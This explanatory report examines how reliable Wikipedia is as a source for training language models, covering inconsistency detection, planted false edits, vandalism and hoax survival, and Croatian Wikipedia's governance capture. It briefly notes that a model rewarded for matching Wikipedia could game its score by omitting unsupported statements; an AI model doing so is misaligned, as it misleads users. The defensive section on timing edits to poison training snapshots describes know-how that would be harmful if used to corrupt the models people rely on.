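*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often an atomic fact in Wikipedia is *inconsistent*, meaning that something else in the corpus contradicts it. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would have made him 34.

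People are good at recognising a contradiction like this once they have both passages, but bad at finding the second passage among millions of articles. Semnani and colleagues therefore built CLAIRE, a program that uses a language model to search for it. Given a fact, the model queries Wikipedia, reads the results and chooses what to look for next, for up to ten steps. It can also request an explanation of an unfamiliar term, or help distinguishing people or things with similar names. It then scores the fact from 0 (fully consistent) to 1 (clearly contradicted), and a person reviews the suspicious cases.

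*At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) examines 700 atomic facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. The CLAIRE system flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Applied to the whole encyclopedia, the interval covers 37.6 million to 121.9 million inconsistent facts. The 80 million in the title is near the middle of that range.

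The 3.3% is a lower bound in the sense that CLAIRE can miss contradictions, and people checked only the facts it flagged. CLAIRE's instructions also tell the model to search all of Wikipedia except the article that the fact came from, a limitation the paper doesn't discuss. It might therefore have missed the contradiction in the Nadiadwala article, whose text claimed several awards while its own table listed one. But "at least 3.3%" is slightly too strong, because the sample could by chance have contained more contradictions than Wikipedia has on average. Allowing for this gives a lower bound of 1.6%.

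### From contradictions to errors

The 3.3% figure is the share of statements that contradict another statement, not the share that are wrong. If the random sample had included Costa's date of birth instead of his age in 1936, CLAIRE should have flagged the date as well, although it is presumably correct. One mistake can make several true statements inconsistent with it, and sometimes both statements in a contradiction are wrong.

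Statements that nothing contradicts can also be false. Let *i* be the share of facts that something else in Wikipedia contradicts, *f* the share of those that are false, and *g* the share of all the other facts that are false. The error rate is then

*e = f·i + g·(1 − i)*

Semnani and colleagues estimated that 3.3% of facts are contradicted, but they didn't estimate what share of the contradicted facts, or of the remaining facts, are false. Suppose half of the contradicted facts are false. If 1% of the remaining facts are also false, the overall error rate is 2.6%. If 5% of them are, it is 6.5%. Almost all of the uncertainty is in the error rate of the remaining facts, because they make up 96.7% of the total.

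There are good reasons to expect *g* to be above zero. A claim about an obscure village may appear in only one article, so no other article can contradict it. Editors may also copy a newspaper's mistake into several articles, which then agree with each other. And anyone inserting a falsehood on purpose can choose one that no other article contradicts.

Retracted research shows how an error can persist without any contradiction. Bayer's column summarises a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, who found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in Wikipedia. They classed 71.6% as problematic, because an editor had added the citation before the retraction, or had added it afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text. These citations stayed for a median of 3.68 years. Corrections came sooner in articles that attracted more human attention, but took longer when other scholars had cited the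 paper often. A bot marks retracted papers in an article's reference list, which helps editors, but it doesn't change the sentence that relied on the paper. That sentence may still be true for other reasons, so the 71.6% isn't an error rate either.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Benchmark designers usually assume that Wikipedia is consistent and that one supporting passage therefore settles a question. Semnani and colleagues tested this assumption on two widely used datasets.

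FEVEROUS is a collection of claims, each labelled by whether Wikipedia's text and tables support or refute it. Of the claims labelled "Supports", 7.3% (± 0.5 points) conflicted with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. One was about François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman born in 1492, who received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in another article dated the title's creation 23 years too early. A benchmark writer who found that table first could have labelled the same claim "Refutes". The table was still wrong when Bayer wrote his review, four years after FEVEROUS came out.

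AmbigQA is a set of question-answer pairs designed so that each question has a single answer in Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues turned the pairs into statements and found that 4.0% (± 1.1 points) of them contradicted other content in the same Wikipedia snapshot.

These figures are not error rates for the answer keys, because a contradicted answer may still be correct, as FEVEROUS's was about the duchy. But if half of the contradicted "Supports" labels in FEVEROUS are wrong, a model that judged all the "Supports" claims correctly would score only about 96%, and could rank below one that had learned the key's mistakes.

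Wikipedia's editors put warning tags on some articles that contradict themselves or one another. In 2024, Hou and colleagues used these tags to build a test called WikiContradict, collecting around 1,200 tagged articles. Bayer quotes them as saying that developers typically strip such tags when they turn Wikipedia into training data. The model then gets the disputed sentence without the warning a human reader would see. But Semnani and colleagues found that editors had already resolved many of the tagged conflicts, so the tags are an imperfect guide.

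### How well software finds contradictions

To test automatic detectors, Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide, a dataset of 955 facts. They started from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as especially important, extracted 89,300 atomic facts from them, and used a simple filter to keep those most likely to have a contradiction. Human annotators labelled 331 of the 955 facts (34.7%) as inconsistent. Because the filter selected for likely contradictions, this share can't be used to estimate how much of Wikipedia in general is inconsistent.

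Of the contradictions, 54.7% were about numbers, and many of those were differences of one, often in a date. Direct or indirect logical conflicts made up 17.5%, and clashing definitions 10.6%. Many of the contradictions would do little harm.

CLAIRE did best on the test half of the dataset, with an AUROC of 75.1%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would get 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The other published scores imply that, at its normal threshold, CLAIRE caught about 168 of the 196 inconsistent facts but also flagged about 119 of the 282 consistent ones. It confused people who shared a name, treated rounded figures as conflicts, and compared populations or prices from different years.

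The catch rate of roughly 86% probably overstates how well CLAIRE finds contradictions. The filter had already removed facts for which a simpler version of the same search found nothing, and the annotators worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered, so the test would mostly lack contradictions that this kind of search can't find. But CLAIRE used GPT-4o, which developers have long since surpassed, so the 75.1% reflects the tools of 2024 rather than what is possible now.

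Semnani and colleagues also gave CLAIRE to eight experienced Wikipedia editors, as a browser extension that highlighted suspicious claims. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident. One was very annoyed by how often it was wrong. Another complained that it flagged a whole list of American buildings because it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive.

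Eight people are too few to estimate the benefit precisely. The researchers had also chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so an editor working through ordinary articles would get more false alarms for each real one. But the trial does suggest that it makes sense for software to find the conflicting passages and for a person to check the original sources and decide between them.

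### Subjects and languages

Semnani and colleagues give inconsistency rates for ten subjects, from 17.7% in history, 16.9% in everyday life and 14.3% in society and social sciences down to 9.4% in technology and 5.6% in mathematics. All ten are higher than the overall rate of 3.3%. If the ten subjects cover the same sample as the overall rate, the subject figures cannot be shares of confirmed contradictions, so they are unreliable as rates of contradiction, let alone as error rates.

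Part of the discrepancy arises because the appendix chart shows *potentially* inconsistent claims, before a person has checked them. But CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the random sample, and the subject rates would average out to that only if about four-fifths of the sample were about mathematics. The rates may come from a different set of facts, or many facts may have fallen outside the ten subjects; the explanation is unclear from the paper. In any case, 23 confirmed contradictions spread over ten subjects would average about two per subject.

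The ranking is plausible, since history is full of disputed dates and numbers, but it could also partly reflect how often articles overlap. Many articles mention the same war, so its dates have many chances to conflict, while a minor theorem may appear only once. The expert reviews can't settle this, because Nature tested only science articles and the 2014 reviews only medical ones. None of them covers the minor celebrities, local politicians and companies that make up so much of the encyclopedia.

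Differences between language editions are even harder to measure. Volunteers write each edition separately, and in 2014 the English one had about 40,000 registered editors, compared with 7,900 for the German one. The English drug articles were more complete than the German ones, at 93.1% against 83.8%, but Kräenbring and colleagues used different textbooks for each language, so the two tests may not have been equally hard. Bayer also lists a 2025 study in which Cappa and colleagues compared tables on the same topics across language editions. They found factual conflicts and singled out the German edition for significant data quality problems. Semnani and colleagues studied only the English edition, so their 3.3% excludes conflicts between languages. A developer who anchors a model to several editions will also bring in the conflicts between them.

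### What is missing

Counts of false statements don't include omissions, which were far more common than errors in the German drug articles. Wikipedia lacked 224 of the statements that both textbooks made, and six pharmacology lecturers judged 84 of these relevant to a basic course. The gaps were largest in pharmacokinetics, which covers how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes a drug and, in this study, how drugs interact. There Wikipedia had only 68.0% of the shared textbook statements.

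Kräenbring and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Clauson and colleagues, who looked up a fixed set of drug questions in Wikipedia and in Medscape, a professional reference. They found answers to 82.5% of the questions in Medscape and 40% in Wikipedia. Wikipedia had few factual errors, but it often lacked doses, interactions and contraindications. Doses were left out deliberately, since Wikipedia's style guide for drug articles discourages them. One reason, according to *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion*, is that a reader could be seriously harmed if somebody corrupted a dose.

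That trade-off is sensible for a human reader, who notices that the dose is missing and looks elsewhere. But a model whose reward depends on support from Wikipedia could raise its score by leaving out statements that Wikipedia doesn't support. If it had recited every statement on which the two German textbooks agreed, at least 16% of its statements would have counted as unsupported by the German Wikipedia of 2013, and 32% of those on pharmacokinetics.

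## How long false edits survive: planted errors and edit histories

The number of errors in Wikipedia at any moment depends on how often new ones appear and how long each one lasts. In August 2026 the false report of Sam Altman's death lasted 42 minutes, but other false claims have lasted for years. Researchers have measured these lifetimes by planting false statements and waiting, or by using the edit history Wikipedia keeps for every article.

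### Experiments with planted errors

In a well-known early test, Alexander Halavais, an assistant professor, made 13 false changes to Wikipedia from a single account. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* reports that he falsely wrote that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years, and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Halavais expected the obscure errors to last for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours and told him off for making things up.

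The philosopher P. D. Magnus got a less flattering result when he measured how often editors quickly correct small inaccurate changes (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, 2008). In November and December 2007 he added short, mostly harmless "fibs" to articles about philosophers. In one, Wittgenstein paid fines for misusing strychnine on the squirrels around his garden. Magnus edited without logging in and tried to prevent editors who found one fib from finding the rest.

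His raw data, published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 fibs in 35 articles. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 of them (42%) and marked three more as doubtful or in need of a source. The other 18 were still there with no warning. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, but that median excludes the 18 fibs that got no response within 48 hours.

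Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", although both the encyclopedia and its community had changed. In *It took me years to write it*, a blog post about the repeat, he passes on a colleague's point that Wikipedia had changed its culture and practices to address at least some of the early worries. Those changes seem to have made little difference to how quickly editors catch small fibs.

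Gregory Kohs, a former editor turned critic, tracked false statements for much longer. *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) quotes his report that 63% of the false statements in 30 articles lasted for weeks or months. One said that inflammation hurts because the body releases rhyolite, a volcanic rock. More than 125,000 readers had viewed that claim and two others. A Washington Post story carried by IOL instead gives 31 articles, with half of the errors still undiscovered after more than two months. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since editors could have found some of the longer-lasting errors before the experiment ended.

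### Why the results differ

An editor who catches one false edit can look up everything else that the same account or internet address has changed. If editors caught Halavais's 13 errors independently, that would be strong evidence that they remove at least four-fifths of such errors within hours. But one editor could have found the first error and then checked the other edits from the same source to find the remaining twelve, in which case the experiment is closer to a single observation.

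The same thing happened to Magnus despite his precautions. Three editors each made three of the 15 removals. If each editor's three removals count as one detection, editors caught 9 fibs out of 30, or 30%.

Magnus's and Kohs's results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Editors removed 42% of Magnus's fibs within two days, and about 37% of Kohs's errors before they had lasted for weeks. Many of the others stayed in both experiments. Both percentages are imprecise because the experiments used so few errors. The 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 58% for Magnus's removals and 22% to 54% for Kohs's.

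The results also depend on which articles are tested. Anderson notes that corrections took about twice as long in Magnus's less prominent articles. In Kohs's test, editors corrected an error about an obscure canal in New York but missed errors about Ecuadorian customs, Indian legends and Japanese history. The Post's reporter linked this pattern to the volunteer editors being largely young, white, Western men. That explanation is plausible, but a handful of articles is too few to establish it.

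These experiments show that Wikipedia doesn't reliably correct itself within days, but they can't be used to estimate a survival rate for false edits in general, because nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those of vandals and careless editors.

### The objection to planting errors

Planting errors misleads readers who never agreed to take part, and it wastes volunteers' time. The experimenter also can't be sure of undoing the damage. After Kohs corrected eight of his 30 articles, an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then began restoring the falsehoods, on the theory that a blocked user's edits must be reverted on sight. Even a prompt clean-up doesn't correct copies that other people have already made, or a newspaper that has repeated the claim.

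One advantage of planting errors is that the experimenter knows which statements are false and when each was added, and so can count errors that no editor notices. Magnus kept the harm small by choosing trivial claims and a short period. Still, planting another thirty false claims would narrow the estimates only slightly, and researchers can study millions of cases in edit histories without misleading anybody.

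### Damage weighted by page views

In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) analysed nearly 58 million versions of articles saved between September 2002 and October 2006. They counted a version as damaged if a later editor restored an earlier text exactly and either left a comment suggesting they were repairing vandalism or used a tool or bot built for such repairs. They estimated how many times people had viewed each damaged version by scaling back server logs from spring 2007 to match Wikipedia's earlier traffic.

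Three human judges checked the rule on 676 reverted versions. Of the versions the rule labelled damaged, 77% were damaged, and it identified 62% of the damaged versions.

The rule flagged 2.1 million incidents. Editors repaired 42% of them within an estimated one view, but 11% lasted beyond 100 views and 0.75%, nearly 16,000 incidents, lasted beyond 1,000. Over the whole period, 188 million of 51 billion views, or 0.37%, were of a damaged article. By October 2006 the share was 0.67%, about one view in 150. The chance of seeing damage had risen roughly fourteenfold since 2003, though the growth seemed to stop once repair bots came into wide use in 2006.

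Most of this damage would not have fooled anyone. Priedhorsky and colleagues had three judges classify 308 incidents, each of which could have more than one type. By majority vote, 53% contained nonsense, 28% offensive text and only 20% misinformation. The judges often disagreed about misinformation. All three identified it in 28 incidents, two in another 34, and only one in another 64.

The method also misses false claims that nobody ever noticed, because it counts a version as damaged only if somebody later repaired it. The 0.37% estimates how often readers met damage that editors eventually recognised, and is weak evidence of how often they met plausible falsehoods.

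Having a person check every edit would take a lot of work, but not an absurd amount. Priedhorsky and colleagues calculated that if each check took 30 seconds, 28,000 people working five minutes a day could check all 280,000 daily edits once.

### Hoax articles

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied whole articles about things that don't exist. They collected 21,218 from the English Wikipedia that editors had flagged as hoaxes and the community had then deleted. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have inspected new articles in a process called patrol, which reached 80% of them within an hour and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured how long a hoax survived from its patrol until someone flagged it.

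| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

After the first hour, detection was very slow. A hoax that survived its first day had a 90% chance of surviving another day, a 50% chance of surviving another month and an 18% chance of surviving another year. The longer a hoax had already lasted, the more likely it was to keep surviving.

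A hoax Wikipedia article about Jar'Edo Wens, a supposed Aboriginal god of "physical might" and "earthly knowledge", lasted nine years and nine months. According to IOL, someone corrected the article's grammar in 2006, and someone else noted three years later that it had no sources. An anonymous user tagged it as a possible hoax in November 2014. By the time an administrator deleted it the following March, the god had appeared in books.

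Most long-lived hoaxes had few readers. The 1,175 that survived at least a week had a median of three views a day, close to the 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. Hoaxes with more daily traffic tended to be caught slightly sooner, but the longest-lived ones collected the most views in total. Of all the hoaxes, 375 had over 1,000 views and 24 had over 10,000.

The percentages cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually found. If another 1,000 were still undiscovered, the share flagged within an hour would be 86%, not 90%. Kumar and colleagues also left out false sentences in otherwise genuine articles, which are hard to collect because Wikipedia has no label that marks a single fact as false. Those sentences may well matter more than hoax articles for a model anchored to Wikipedia.

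### How well people and software recognise hoaxes

Kumar and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers could spot a hoax. They took 64 successful hoaxes, each of which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day, and matched them with genuine articles of similar length and formatting to make 320 pairs. Ten people recruited online saw each pair and had to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links.

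The participants were right 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to trust articles that were long and looked like typical Wikipedia pages. A trained classifier got 86% on the same pairs. Its advantage came from information the participants didn't have, such as the record of the account that created the article and the article's connections to the rest of the encyclopedia. When the researchers limited it to the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. People might have done much better with the edit history, so this is weaker evidence against human judgement than the gap in scores suggests.

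The classifier also found hoaxes that were still live. One was an article on "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had survived for six years and eleven months.

In a separate test with equal numbers of hoaxes and genuine articles, the classifier was right 92% of the time. Its flags would be much less reliable on the real encyclopedia, where hoaxes are rare. Suppose one article in 1,000 is a hoax and the classifier correctly identifies 92% of each kind. In a million articles, it would flag 920 of the 1,000 hoaxes and 79,920 genuine articles, so only about one flag in 88 would be correct. Such a tool can give volunteers a shorter list to check, but it should not delete articles itself.

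### Automatic reversion and newer evidence

Bots that revert vandalism face the same trade-off between catching bad edits and sparing good ones. The operators of ClueBot NG have reported that it catches about 40% of vandalism when set to revert no more than 0.1% of good edits by mistake, which leaves human volunteers to find the rest. A higher limit would catch more vandalism but would also drive away well-meaning newcomers.

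Wikipedia's defences have changed so much since 2006 that the one-in-150 figure shouldn't be quoted as today's risk, but more recent evidence shows the same contrast between fast and slow corrections. Volunteers reverted the false edits to Altman's article within the hour, while outdated citations of retracted papers typically stayed for years. Shi and colleagues describe the handling of those citations as a "much slower and uneven response" in Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. The articles containing uncorrected citations had over 250 million views by October 2024, though many of those readers would never have reached the sentence with the citation.

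Retractions, though not vandalism, show a limit of any defence that works by inspecting edits. When a journal retracts a paper, the Wikipedia article that relies on it doesn't change, so a bot like ClueBot NG has no edit to score.

### The long tail, and why readers and copies differ

Even when most errors are fixed within minutes, many old ones can remain, because a few long-lived errors dominate the average lifetime. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the 90% of hoaxes flagged within an hour add at most 54 minutes to the average lifetime, while the 1% that lasted over a year add at least 3.65 days.

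If false claims arrive at a steady rate, the number present at any moment is

*false claims present = claims inserted per day × average lifetime in days*

Suppose people have been inserting 1,000 false claims a day for more than a year. For simplicity, each claim lasts 15 minutes, a week or a year, and the quickly corrected ones are in busy articles. All the numbers are invented.

| Lifetime | Inserted per day | Daily views of each article | Total views of a day's claims before removal | Present in a snapshot |
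|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 900 | 9,600 | 90,000 | 9 |
| 1 week | 90 | 100 | 63,000 | 630 |
| 1 year | 10 | 3 | 10,950 | 3,650 |

The median lifetime of a false claim is 15 minutes, yet a snapshot contains about 4,290 false claims. Short-lived claims make up 55% of the false claims readers see but only 0.2% of those in the snapshot, while year-long claims make up 7% and 85% respectively.

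Real false edits vary just as widely in how long they survive. In October 2006 vandals kept attacking the article "Wiki". Editors repaired most of the damage within minutes or hours, but the attacks were so frequent that 330,000 of the article's 3.1 million views that month showed a damaged version. A false claim linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed in his biography for months. According to The Signpost's *Study examines Wikipedia authorship, vandalism repair* (2007), few readers probably saw it at the time, but any snapshot made during those months would have contained it.

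Which measure matters depends on how a developer uses the corpus. A chatbot that retrieves live articles is exposed to false edits much as readers are, because people ask most often about popular subjects. A model that uses a snapshot is trained on little-read articles as well as popular ones, and page views don't affect how much text each contributes. For that model, a median reversion time of a few minutes is only slightly reassuring, but those minutes matter a great deal if somebody times an edit to be live when the snapshot is made.

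## Can a snapshot be poisoned: the published feasibility study

A snapshot keeps any false edit that was live when the snapshot was taken, even if volunteers reverted the edit a minute later. Ordinary vandalism gets into a snapshot by chance, but somebody might put a false edit there on purpose. That would be *data poisoning*, which means placing false or harmful text in data so that a model trained on it misbehaves.

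*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an attacker could get anything into a model's training data. Most research on data poisoning has assumed that an attacker can, and has studied the damage that would follow. The researchers, most of them at Google and ETH Zurich, presented the work in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. They knew of no real case of anyone poisoning a web-scale data set.

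Part of their paper covers Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia forbids automated programs from scraping the live site, so developers who want the whole encyclopedia download a snapshot. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model from Google, and a multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on 104 language editions of Wikipedia.

### A study that edited nothing

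Carlini and colleagues worked only from public records of edits to the English Wikipedia. Inserting false edits and checking which ended up in a snapshot would have been a more direct test, but they thought this would be unethical and accepted a less accurate result. They took 18 months of edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, and identified reversions by the words editors typically use in their comments. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and counted the time between the two as the lifetime of the bad edit.

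| Time since the bad edit | Share already reverted | Still live, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 500 |
| 30 minutes | about 65% | 350 |
| 1 hour | about 68% | 320 |
| 1 day | 90% | 100 |

As with hoax articles, correction is fast at first and then very slow. Editors removed half of the bad edits in the first five minutes, but only about another 3% between the thirtieth minute and the sixtieth. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

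These lifetimes are rough estimates. The method underestimates a bad edit's lifetime if other edits came between it and the reversion. Some of the reversions will also have undone well-meant edits or been part of an argument between editors.

A bigger problem is that the data, like those in the 2007 study of damaged articles, leave out false claims that nobody noticed. Much of what editors catch is obvious, so the table probably shows close to the best they would do against a plausible false sentence. Editors had removed only 42% of Magnus's fibs after two days.

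### What the 6.5% means

Carlini and colleagues used these lifetimes and the records of past snapshots to estimate that a malicious edit could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. This is far below 32% because they counted an attempt as a failure whenever they couldn't tell from the records whether it would have succeeded.

The 6.5% figure is the average chance that a malicious edit reaches the snapshot, with one attempt per article, rather than the share of the encyclopedia that one person could corrupt at once. If 1,000 articles each received one malicious edit, about 65 of those edits would be expected to reach the snapshot. The calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast an account can edit, and the blocks that administrators would impose on anyone who vandalised articles in bulk. Carlini and colleagues accept that these would probably keep the real share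 below 6.5%. But the calculation also leaves out repeated attempts on the same article, which would raise the chance for that article.

Limits and blocks protect well against mass vandalism, but they do much less when an attacker targets only a few articles. Since a few well-chosen falsehoods can do serious harm, the chance of poisoning a single article matters more here than the total poisoned across the encyclopedia.

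The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions appeared more exposed than the English one. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the copies were made, rather than to slower volunteers. The figures for small editions are less certain. Sparse edit records led to very low estimates for some of them, such as Slovak and Slovenian, and none of the researchers was an active contributor to any edition, so their lists of words that mark a reversion were imperfect. The German, Chinese and Czech editions are missing because the researchers couldn't get the snapshots they needed.

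A high figure matters more for a small language than for English, because multilingual data sets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia and may contain little other text in that language to contradict a false sentence.

### From the snapshot to the model

All these percentages are about text entering the corpus. Carlini and colleagues trained no language model on altered Wikipedia text, though they did train a model on altered data for the image collections the paper also covers. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites the 6.5% and adds that it was still unclear whether controlling even 0.1% of the training data would be enough to change how a model behaves, which only training experiments can show.

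Developers also filter text before training on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, object that earlier work ignored this step and concentrated on Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text. They simulated planting comments on ordinary web pages, without posting any. Of the pages that still contained the comment after text extraction, only 5.5% passed the filters.

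That figure shouldn't be applied to Wikipedia, which developers usually treat as a trusted source and probably filter less. The filters are a weak defence against a well-written false sentence, because they screen for things like repetition, the wrong language and poor writing rather than factual errors. The planted comments did not fare significantly worse than the genuine ones they replaced. Some developers now have a model rewrite the text before training, and Graf and colleagues tested this too. The rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived it.

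The objection that Wikipedia is a tiny share of the training data is also weaker when a model is anchored to Wikipedia. When a model is rewarded for stating facts that match a snapshot, as in *KnowRL*, the reward for repeating a false sentence from the snapshot doesn't depend on the rest of the web.

### Two ways of protecting a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation about the weakness before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. The paper proposes two defences that both give volunteers more time to find a false edit before it can become permanent.

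The first defence is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Outsiders then can't know when any particular article will be copied, and a false edit has to stay live for the whole period to be certain of being included. Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and editors remove a false edit after 2.5 hours, the average in the paper. The chance that the edit is live when its article is copied is at most 2.5 ÷ 24, or about 10%. On this basis, Carlini and colleagues estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles. They assume that nobody restores the false text after editors remove it.

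By the paper's own figures, 89.5% is slightly too high. One bad edit in ten lasts more than a day, and any of these present when the copying starts will be in the snapshot whatever the order. Another 22% last between an hour and a day, so each has at least a one-in-24 chance of inclusion. Together these account for at least 10.9% of bad edits, which leaves no more than 89.1% protected. The difference hardly matters in itself, but the calculation shows that almost all the remaining risk comes from edits that last more than a day, which random order does not keep out.

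The second defence is a *holding period*. Wikimedia would copy an article, wait, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during the wait, and then release the snapshot. It would ignore changes anyone else made during the wait, since including them would give attackers another chance to tamper with the text.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Out of every 1,000 bad edits, 100 would then end up in the snapshot instead of 500. The extra day would hardly matter to a project like *KnowRL*, whose snapshot was already more than a year old.

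The false report of Sam Altman's death lasted 42 minutes, so a one-day wait would have kept it out. But the fivefold improvement applies only to edits that editors eventually revert. Suppose that for every 1,000 of those, another 200 false claims go unnoticed. The wait then cuts the number surviving from 700 (500 + 200) to 300 (100 + 200), a factor of 2.3. For small, believable errors the benefit could be smaller still, since even a two-day wait would have let through more than half of Magnus's fibs.

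No practical delay would be long enough to catch errors that last for years, such as the outdated citations of retracted papers or the Jar'Edo Wens hoax. A delay is also less useful for little-watched articles and small language editions, because volunteers take longer to correct them.

Carlini and colleagues concede most of this. Their defences make poisoning harder without preventing it, and both depend on somebody recognising a malicious edit. They are especially doubtful about catching slow, subtle changes that look valid to a human reviewer. The conference's reviewers similarly complained that the paper could have said more about how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones. Telling them apart is the harder problem, and a longer holding period doesn't solve it. A holding period also gives the trusted moderators the final say over what the snapshot contains, so its value depends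 on how good they are.

### What a hash proves

The conference's reviewers also objected that the attacks worked "only in situations where standard integrity protection measures are absent." The usual measure is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is infeasible in practice. Anyone who downloads a file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

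Carlini and colleagues replied that every large data set of the previous decade lacked the protection. That is a good answer for image collections, which are often lists of web addresses. The picture at an address can change after someone compiles the list, and a hash makes the change detectable. Six of the collections they studied now publish hashes.

Hashes don't help with the Wikipedia problem, because the false sentence is already in the original file when the hash is calculated. Every later copy will therefore match. A match proves only that the copy is the one the publisher released, not that the text is true.

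A hash mismatch also proves little about truth. Carlini and colleagues downloaded a collection of 3.3 million captioned images in 2018 and again in 2023. About 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others, which changes the hash without making the picture false. A developer who kept only the exact matches would have lost two-thirds of the collection.

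Each completed export of Wikimedia's newer snapshots comes with a list of hashes that users can check their downloads against, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The hashes help users detect damaged files and tampering by a third party. They also let researchers confirm that they trained on exactly the same text, including its mistakes.

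### Wikimedia's new export

Wikimedia has since changed how it makes and publishes snapshots. In January 2026, it decided to publish the files from a new export system alongside the old ones and to release both only once a month, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). This ended the extra mid-month release. One user complained that the cut had broken people's workflows without notice, and a staff member agreed that the foundation should have announced it first.

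The older system still exists. The foundation deprecated two sets of text files, one with the current text of all pages and one with their full history, and advises people to stop using them. It kept the separate database tables and a third set of text files, which contains the articles and their supporting pages, and said it had no plan to remove that third set.

The new export instead draws on an internal table, refreshed daily, that holds the current text of every page on every Wikimedia site (Wikimedia Foundation, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The stated reason for the change is reliability. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) lists the aims of guaranteeing a level of service and eventually switching off the old text export. Even the remaining files from the older system may not be made as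 they were in 2022, since Wikimedia Foundation staff mention that a new system for running the dumps went live in July 2025.

None of these notices covers poisoning, random order or a holding period. The foundation does not appear to have said publicly whether it adopted either defence, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement. The 6.5% and the figures for other languages therefore apply to the 2022 process, and the new export could be either more or less exposed.

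## Cases in which a group or owner controlled the text

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia. They kept false text in it and slanted its history articles toward the views of the Croatian far right. Any snapshot from those years would have contained their version, however long Wikimedia had waited before releasing it, because a holding period relies on trusted moderators to remove false edits.

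### Croatian Wikipedia

Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that the Croatian article of 2017 to 2020 called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' low death tolls the same weight as historians' figures. The Croatian historian Hrvoje Klasić pointed out that Jasenovac was in part a labour camp, but that calling it only that was misleading. A fact-checking method that tests each claim separately could therefore have accepted the label as true.

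The group's power came from three kinds of special account. Administrators can block users and protect pages, and bureaucrats appoint administrators. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch *sockpuppets*, extra accounts that one person runs in secret. A founder of the Serbian edition told Kharazian and colleagues that one of the group's leaders was for a time "practically the only active bureaucrat" on the Croatian edition. Another interviewee said that a second leader had installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data. The group settled its positions in private chats, presented them as consensus, and reverted or blocked editors who objected.

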